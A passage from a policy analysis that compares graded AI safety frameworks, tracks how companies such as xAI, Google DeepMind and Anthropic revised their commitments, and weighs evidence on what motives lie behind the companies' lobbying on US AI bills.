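The 16 companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights. The researchers scored each company on three questions: whether it secures the weights against hackers, runs a program to detect disloyal insiders, and limits which employees can reach the weights. They could award only eight of 48 possible points, an average of 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

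A company that scored zero may still have protected its model weights. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish what they had done, and describing security measures in detail could help a thief. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own. But secrecy is only a partial excuse, because a company can confirm that it has an insider-threat program without explaining how the program works.

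Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments as well as the companies. The text often didn't specify what would count as keeping a promise, and the White House set up no way to monitor compliance. The 2026 Accord improves on this by adding dates and outside auditors.

### Twelve frameworks against other industries' practice

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the nonprofit SaferAI graded what 12 companies promised rather than whether they kept their promises, because weak promises are easy to keep. They compared the companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

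The assessment used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, measuring them against set limits, reducing them, and governing the people who make the decisions. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores.

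Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The table lists some of the weakest areas.

| What the researchers looked for | Result across 12 frameworks |
|---|---|
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All scored 0% |
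| A process for discovering unknown kinds of risk | Nine scored 0%, and the rest at most 10% |
| A limit on risk that combines probability and severity | None above 10% |
| A measurable standard for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| Measures against loss of control | Median 6% |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | Median 0%; Anthropic scored 75% |
| Internal audit of risk management | Seven scored 0%; Microsoft led with 50% |

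Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with 10 of the 12 scoring at least 50% on that criterion. So most frameworks explain how the company decides, but few give outsiders a way to show that a decision was wrong, or give anyone inside the company a clear duty to challenge it.

Immature science explains some of these gaps better than others. Nobody has a proven method for calculating the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, and even a framework combining the best clauses on measuring risk would score only 39%. But banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. A framework combining the best governance clauses would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Companies can appoint auditors without any scientific advance, so gaps in governance are better evidence of a choice than gaps in risk measurement. That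 choice may only be about what to publish, since a large corporation could have auditors that its AI framework doesn't mention.

Some of the firmest promises came from companies that may find them easy to make. G42 scored 90% both for its risk committee and for promising annual outside audits. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they promise. A company gives up little by promising to stop at a dangerous capability if its models are nowhere near it.

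### One clause, from threshold to revision

The most important clause in a safety framework specifies what happens when a model becomes too dangerous. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues graded, had one of the more detailed clauses of this kind. The table compares it with a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos of SaferAI and his colleagues, using Stelling and colleagues' description of the proposal and the criteria they drew from it.

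| Question | Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Independent proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger level? | Anthropic, in words | The company, as a probability and severity of harm, with outside advice |
| Who judges whether a model has reached it? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company, using measurable indicators that outsiders can check and test again |
| What follows? | Stronger safeguards, and a pause in training more capable models if they fall short | Safeguards must meet a matching threshold, or development or deployment pauses |
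| Who may change the rule? | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board | The company, but a stated limit makes any loosening visible |

Suppose a new model might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's policy, employees would write a report on what the model could do, and the two executives would "make the ultimate determination". If they decided the danger was real, safeguards would have to make it "highly unlikely" that users with realistic resources could consistently get help that "greatly increases" their ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy sets no numerical threshold that an outsider could use to show that the safeguards were too weak.

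As an example with invented numbers, the company might state under the independent proposal that it accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It would then set a warning level, such as amateurs succeeding at a harmless practice task twice as often with the model's help. Once the model reached that level, its safeguards would have to stop skilled testers in at least 99% of attempts. If testers got past them 3% of the time, the company would have to pause until it fixed the problem, even if its executives disagreed.

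That rule is easier to enforce but not necessarily safer. The company would have to show that a 1% failure rate keeps the annual risk below 1 in 10,000, and none of the 12 frameworks contains an adequate argument of this kind. If the number is badly chosen, the company could approve a dangerous model on grounds that look scientific.

The independent text also lets the company choose its own limit, so the two texts differ more over whether others can see how the company uses its power than over who holds it. Their biggest substantive difference concerns competitors. Anthropic wrote in its policy that if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The proposal ties safeguards to the amount of risk, and a risk isn't treated as acceptable just because a competitor has taken it.

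### How companies revised their frameworks

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework that promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement. In the August version, the company dropped the promise of outside testing and wrote that it "may notify" the authorities. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. The timing looks bad for xAI, but it doesn't prove that the company removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

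Google DeepMind also replaced exact terms with vaguer ones in version 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 had defined one danger level as AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020 to 2024 pace. The new version referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates. It also replaced the names of three safety councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues found no clear reason for these changes either.

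In version 3 of its policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, it published a long explanation of why it thought the change was appropriate. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, Anthropic would now merely consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. The index reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

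One reasonable argument for making safeguards depend on competitors is that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, the public may face nearly the same danger from less careful companies. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors use weaker safeguards. But standards that depend on each other can also weaken together. Suppose three companies each block 99% of attempts to misuse their models. If one lets its rate drop to 95%, the other two can cite it and do the same, and any later cut would start from 95%.

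A law binding every developer would solve this problem, so the explanation can be tested. A company that gave up a promise only because its competitors had not made it should want legislators to impose that promise on everyone. Anthropic partly passes this test. Four months after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, it called for government power to block dangerous models, but its October bill made that power hard to use. OpenAI's June blueprint would have let a developer release a model even after a worrying government evaluation.

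Companies have tightened their frameworks too. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework, and Meta with describing in more detail how it identifies risks. Anthropic's 2025 policy limited outside review to whether the company had followed its own procedures. By 2026, the company had also committed to outside reviews of its risk reports, which address the dangers of its models.

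The index links the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. This fits the theory of self-regulation, in which companies do more when the government is about to act. However, laws like SB 53, which penalize developers for breaking their own frameworks, may discourage firm wording. A company can break a promise like "we will test every three months" but can hardly break "we may test as appropriate." This incentive can't fully explain xAI's retreat in August 2025, because Newsom didn't sign SB 53 until the following month.

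Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for legal compliance, which it published in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues considered it less comprehensive than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If regulators can enforce only the compliance documents, the companies' more ambitious promises will remain voluntary.

### How far to trust the grades

The latest *AI Safety Index*, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Seven experts graded the areas they knew, using public evidence up to 3 June and survey answers from five of the companies. Unlike Stelling and colleagues, they judged conduct as well as text.

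| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and none got more than a D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. The evidence on pause pledges supports that interpretation, but the fuller frameworks and new audit commitments don't.

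Scores depend heavily on the criteria graders choose. Companies averaged 53% when Wang and colleagues measured them against their own promises, but the median was 18% when Stelling and colleagues used standards from older industries. Neither figure measures how safe a company is. Rankings can change too. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in the 2025 study but lost to it in the index. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's text contained more explicit commitments, while other graders also counted research and published test results.

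Some graders have aims of their own. One indicator in the index is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Under another, companies get credit for answering the institute's survey. Each is one of ten indicators in its area, and there are six areas, so with equal weights each would count for a sixtieth of the overall grade. But the experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how much these indicators mattered. The panel included Sneha Revanur, who leads Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel attacked Anthropic's October bill.

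SaferAI also has conflicts of interest. Campos helped write both the proposal and the study that used it as a standard, and SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which came third. The study discloses the work for G42 and publishes the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can regrade any clause themselves. The index also used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence to grade frameworks. The two sets of framework grades are not fully independent, so the fact that both put Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead is weaker confirmation than it seems.

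These objections apply more to the overall grades than to the missing clauses. A reader who rejects nuclear power as a model for AI can still check that none of the 12 companies promised not to interfere with evaluators' findings.

Published text can also give a false picture of what a company does. Some companies may take precautions they don't describe, a possibility Wang and colleagues acknowledge for model weights. Others don't act in line with what they publish. xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well in the index, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the signer from criticizing the company. OpenAI earned credit for outside testing, but told the institute that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

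Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't tell a careful company with a thin framework from a careless one with a detailed framework unless someone independent audits both. The Accord's auditors could supply the evidence needed to tell them apart if they examine what companies do and can publish their findings without the companies' approval.

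## Interviews, leaks and company statements: what they say about motive

Researchers who grade a safety framework can judge what a company wrote, but not why. More direct evidence of motive comes from people who watch companies lobby, from drafts that companies meant to keep private, and from companies' explanations of their own texts. Outsiders still have to guess at a company's intentions, and insiders have reasons to describe those intentions favorably.

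### What policy experts saw in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with experts about what companies wanted from American AI policy and how they pursued it. Wei conducted the interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation. Wei showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

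| Channel | Example | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Promoting a company's own safety policy as the starting point for law | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners with officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding university research that later informs policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of training data | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to famous executives or engineers | 7 |
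| Media capture | Influence over press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money for sympathetic candidates | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. The possibility that companies were using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One said that developers had not yet turned their models into successful products, which is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". That reason still holds, because a company that can pay for such a run can also pay for an audit.

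The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought some companies sincerely want to protect public safety. Another suspected that a large company may support a rule for political advantage when its competitors are doing something unpopular. The former congressional staffer thought large companies may want their existing practices written into law, so they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts the same behavior.

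The count for agenda-setting is the most useful result because comparing successive drafts can't detect this kind of influence. One expert worried that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in effect set the agenda for regulation. Eighteen months later, Wiener built SB 53 on companies' voluntary commitments. Using a different method, Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite less evidence in their public comments than other organizations do, which fits the low count for information overload.

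The counts show which channels experts had noticed after seeing a list, not how much each channel changed any law. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so they learned how companies' motives looked from outside. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but the United States had hardly any binding AI policy in early 2024.

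### Does immature science excuse weak rules?

The former staffer also told Wei that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know more than legislators. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies also use protective technology to influence regulation. Encryption, for example, protects users' messages but also spares a company the cost of handing them to regulators.

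Yew and Judge argue that companies developing frontier models make two claims about evaluations, the tests of what a model can do. The companies say evaluations are rigorous enough to support voluntary promises of the form "if a model reaches this level, we will add these safeguards", but also that the science of evaluation is too "nascent" for detailed laws. If officials accept both claims, they will pay for more research and leave companies' own frameworks in place. Yew and Judge cite OpenAI's 2023 advice to the American government to help evaluation practices mature, and a 2024 letter about SB 1047 in which Amodei called the nascency of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

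The SB 1047 case supports only part of this argument. Letting each developer write its own safety protocol would have kept Anthropic in control of its own standard, but the company wanted the protocols backed by fines and liability. Yew and Judge also quote the letter on the "benefits of pushing AI companies to invest in developing this science", which reads more like a reason to pass a law.

Companies' later actions are better evidence of motive. A company that cited immature science only to delay regulation would keep doing so until the science matured. Anthropic instead called for compulsory testing in June 2026, although nobody yet had a proven way to calculate the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's blueprint from the same month fits the delay motive better, since it would postpone compulsory federal tests until the testing body had enough expertise. OpenAI may have had a good reason for this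 condition, because tests by an unprepared agency could give false reassurance.

Yew and Judge describe how a technical claim can help a company even if the claim is true and the company believes it. They don't argue that evaluations are useless or that companies are insincere about them.

### Amodei explains Anthropic's drafts

On 7 December 2026, Amodei gave an unusually detailed account of Anthropic's lobbying in a post on X, replying to a safety advocate whose article had questioned whether the company's actions match its public positions. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) includes a full Chinese translation of the post.

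Amodei writes that Anthropic concluded in 2024 that SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and that all the large companies disliked it far more than ordinary legislation. For several weeks, he spent hours a day reading the bill, asking other companies about their concerns and studying skeptics such as Ball. He drafted several alternative designs, discussed them with the bill's sponsor, and wrote most of the letter that requested amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks this nearly worked, but the companies found even the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic was unwilling to concede more. He also writes that one investor made an extreme threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill completely.

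Later bills are consistent with this view of politics. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 and California's Adam's Law, and both passed. But companies also endorse bills they expect to pass anyway, as OpenAI probably did with Adam's Law, so these cases don't show that a company's support was necessary.

Political realism also can't explain everything Anthropic requested. Its two burdensome requests, on publishing protocols and sharing liability, would have made the bill less attractive to the companies it was trying to win over. These requests are some of the best evidence that Anthropic wanted parts of the bill to work.

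Amodei gives a similar explanation for SB 53. He says Anthropic had written a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill, but the sponsor had to compromise until a second large AI company was at least neutral. The legislature's analysis attributed the late cuts to "opposition concerns" and named mostly trade associations. If Amodei is right, the sponsor also had to satisfy at least one AI company. He doesn't name it, and readers can't check how much stronger Anthropic's draft was without seeing it.

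While working on SB 1047, Amodei also read economic theory to check critics' claims of regulatory capture. He concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that critics mostly apply the idea to AI in ways that make no sense. He has a good case against the claim that large companies use strict rules to keep out small ones. In an August 2026 post archived by The Code, he wrote that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and both SB 53 and SB 1047 exempted small developers.

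But Wei's experts were more worried about companies weakening rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Amodei's account supports that worry. He says large companies opposed one bill until the governor vetoed it, and the sponsor of the next bill weakened it to satisfy one of those companies. This does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, but it is testimony from an insider about the kind of pressure they describe.

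### The bill he had not read

Amodei attributes the leaked October text mainly to careless drafting by Anthropic. Some congressional offices had asked for the company's framework in legislative language, and he told his team to go ahead, to show that Anthropic was serious. He writes that the company never intended the text as a complete plan, or even as an opening position for negotiations over a 2027 law. He takes responsibility for two mistakes: the team packaged the text in a way that made it look like a finished bill, and its preemption clause was too broad. He had not read the text, but says he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington if Anthropic had been making a major effort to pass a bill.

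EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) presents the legislative text as the work of a team that exceeded its task, which puts more of the blame on the staff than Amodei does.

Some evidence from October supports his account. Cimino had already mentioned the congressional requests, and in the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he added that Amodei's ideas about pacing AI development were too new for the company to know whether it could turn them into legislation. So the company was already describing the draft as incomplete. But according to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic spokesperson had called the draft "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". That description is hard to reconcile with a text that was not even meant to open negotiations.

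Carelessness would also be a better explanation if some of the mistakes had hurt developers, since a hurried drafter might make a duty too strict or a fine too high. The only substantive error that Amodei admits, the broad preemption clause, would have helped them. An unreviewed draft can also show what a company's policy staff consider normal when their chief executive isn't checking.

Amodei says that Anthropic's private advocacy has matched its published proposals exactly. The October text contradicts this on preemption. As Hashim describes it, the bill also left out the rulemaking on evaluators that the June framework had allowed for, and Amodei does not explain that difference in his post.

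He does defend making an agency go to court before it can block a model. He argues that agencies that can block releases at will often lack a disciplined process and may approve more than they should. An agency that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous, so a rule that looks lenient may be strict in practice. He attributes this view to Anthropic's experience training and releasing models.

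The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't require a judge to rule before officials act. The FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend a model first and defend the decision in court later, which would impose much of the same discipline. An agency that has to win a lawsuit before it can act may also decide not to try. Anthropic's experience training models gives it no special authority on how agencies behave under judicial review.

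Amodei's post also made commitments that outsiders can check. Anthropic will support internal risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and limits on releasing models that fail safety requirements. He now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. This is a clearer position on state law than in the June framework, which accepted some preemption in exchange for a strong federal system.

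The early responses that EconoTimes describes were about competition rather than the text's history. Some social media users asked whether Anthropic's strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors. A week earlier, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) had described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals.

### Does a company's position predict what it asks for?

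If companies wrote rules only to suit their businesses, similar businesses should ask for similar rules. The table compares four developers and a major investor.

| Company | Relevant business position | Some of its requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells access to models whose weights it keeps private; has fought parts of the federal government | Compulsory testing and audits; a court's approval before the government blocks a model |
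| OpenAI | Sells access to its best models and keeps their weights private | Compulsory federal tests without a power to block; preemption of state frontier laws |
| Google | Sells access to its best models, but has many other sources of income | An open-source exemption from the EU AI Act; preemption of state laws |
| Meta | Released the weights of its Llama models | No export controls on open weights; preemption of state laws |
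| Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in many technology start-ups | Candidates who oppose "misguided regulatory policy" |

A company's size is a poor guide to which AI rules it will support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all train very large models and sell access to them, but The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with the other two about a Massachusetts proposal. It would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic has pushed for bills stronger than SB 53. Anthropic's own June framework asked for risk reports only every six months. A company that only wanted the law to match what it had already proposed would have little reason to support the Massachusetts proposal.

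Whether a company releases its models' weights predicts more about the rules it asks for. Meta can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so it would find a duty to be able to shut models down especially hard to meet. According to Yew and Judge, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. But Google asked for an open-source exemption from the European rules in 2021, and the final Act contains a limited one. Google keeps its best models private, so a company can want such an exemption without depending on open-weight releases.

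Investors' opposition to AI regulation is harder to explain by compliance costs alone. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes strict state regulation of AI. Amodei says Anthropic has paid for efforts to counter the committee. Most frontier bills exempt start-ups, so the firms in an investor's portfolio would rarely have to comply. Those firms could still be harmed if the rules discouraged large companies from releasing models that start-ups can use for free. Investors may also expect the thresholds for coverage to fall, or may just dislike regulation. Brockman's donations show that a company's leaders can support a campaign more hostile to regulation than the company's own policy papers.

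Relations with the government help explain the form of Anthropic's requests. According to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026 in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department's export-control order followed in June. Anthropic had just won protection from a judge, so it had an obvious reason to want judges involved in the next dispute. But distrust of officials doesn't predict how much regulation a company will accept. OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the Defense Department, yet its blueprint gave the government no power to block a model.

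Reputation may also be a motive. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer, so it gains from supporting strict rules in public and loses when a weak private draft becomes public. Gold (2026) writes in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company was "on the defensive" after the October leak. A company that cared only about its reputation would ask for more in public than in private. Wei and colleagues say that many companies do this, and the October bill fits the pattern. Anthropic's stronger draft of SB 53 would count against the pattern, if the draft is as Amodei describes.

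### Which motive fits which evidence

The table sets some of the main pieces of evidence against the explanations they favor.

| Evidence | Explanation it favors | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's backing for SB 3444, which did little except limit liability | Self-protection | OpenAI later said it did not support the safe harbor |
| The clause in Anthropic's October bill that counts a developer's losses | Self-protection | Courts commonly weigh both sides' losses before granting an injunction |
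| Anthropic's computing threshold, ten times lower than California's | Burdening rivals | The financial test exempts small companies |
| Anthropic's requirement that a court approve a block | Distrust of the executive | A quick review after a suspension would also limit abuse |
| Amodei's account of SB 1047 and SB 53 | Political realism | He is the main witness, and he wrote it after the leak |
| The broad preemption clause in the October bill | Careless delegation | The mistake favored developers |
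| Anthropic's position on the Massachusetts proposal | None of these; concern about the risk fits better | Frequent evaluations may cost Anthropic less than its competitors |

The idea that large companies want to burden start-ups with regulation has many supporters but little evidence. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, objects that a ten-person start-up could not comply with the rules Amodei wants, but the financial test in Anthropic's June framework would exempt such a company. David Sacks, an investor who has served as the White House's AI adviser, has similarly criticized Amodei's proposals by comparing them to the offices that license American drivers. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) counters that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Ball, another skeptic of central regulation, writes that the technology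 industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It is more plausible that large companies want to burden competitors of similar size, particularly those that train models cheaply or release their weights.

It is harder to tell self-protection from political realism, because either motive would lead a company to propose weak terms to a hostile legislature. The FRONTIER Act's bipartisan sponsorship counts against political realism as an explanation for the October text. Political realism fits the SB 1047 amendments better, since the governor vetoed even the softened bill.

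A company with either motive can also distrust the executive branch. It may reasonably fear a vindictive official and also welcome the delay a lawsuit would cause. One way to tell which matters more to the company is to offer it a fast, independent review that begins after the model comes off the market. A company worried mainly about abuse could accept this, but one worried mainly about lost sales would still object.

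Amodei says Anthropic will support bills, or propose amendments to them, depending on how well they match its five commitments. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed evaluators access to a developer's staff and systems, which is close to one of those commitments. It would also let officials suspend a model before a judge rules. Anthropic's amendments to that bill would be better evidence of its priorities than the December post, especially if the company had to choose between stronger evaluators and a narrower power to suspend models.
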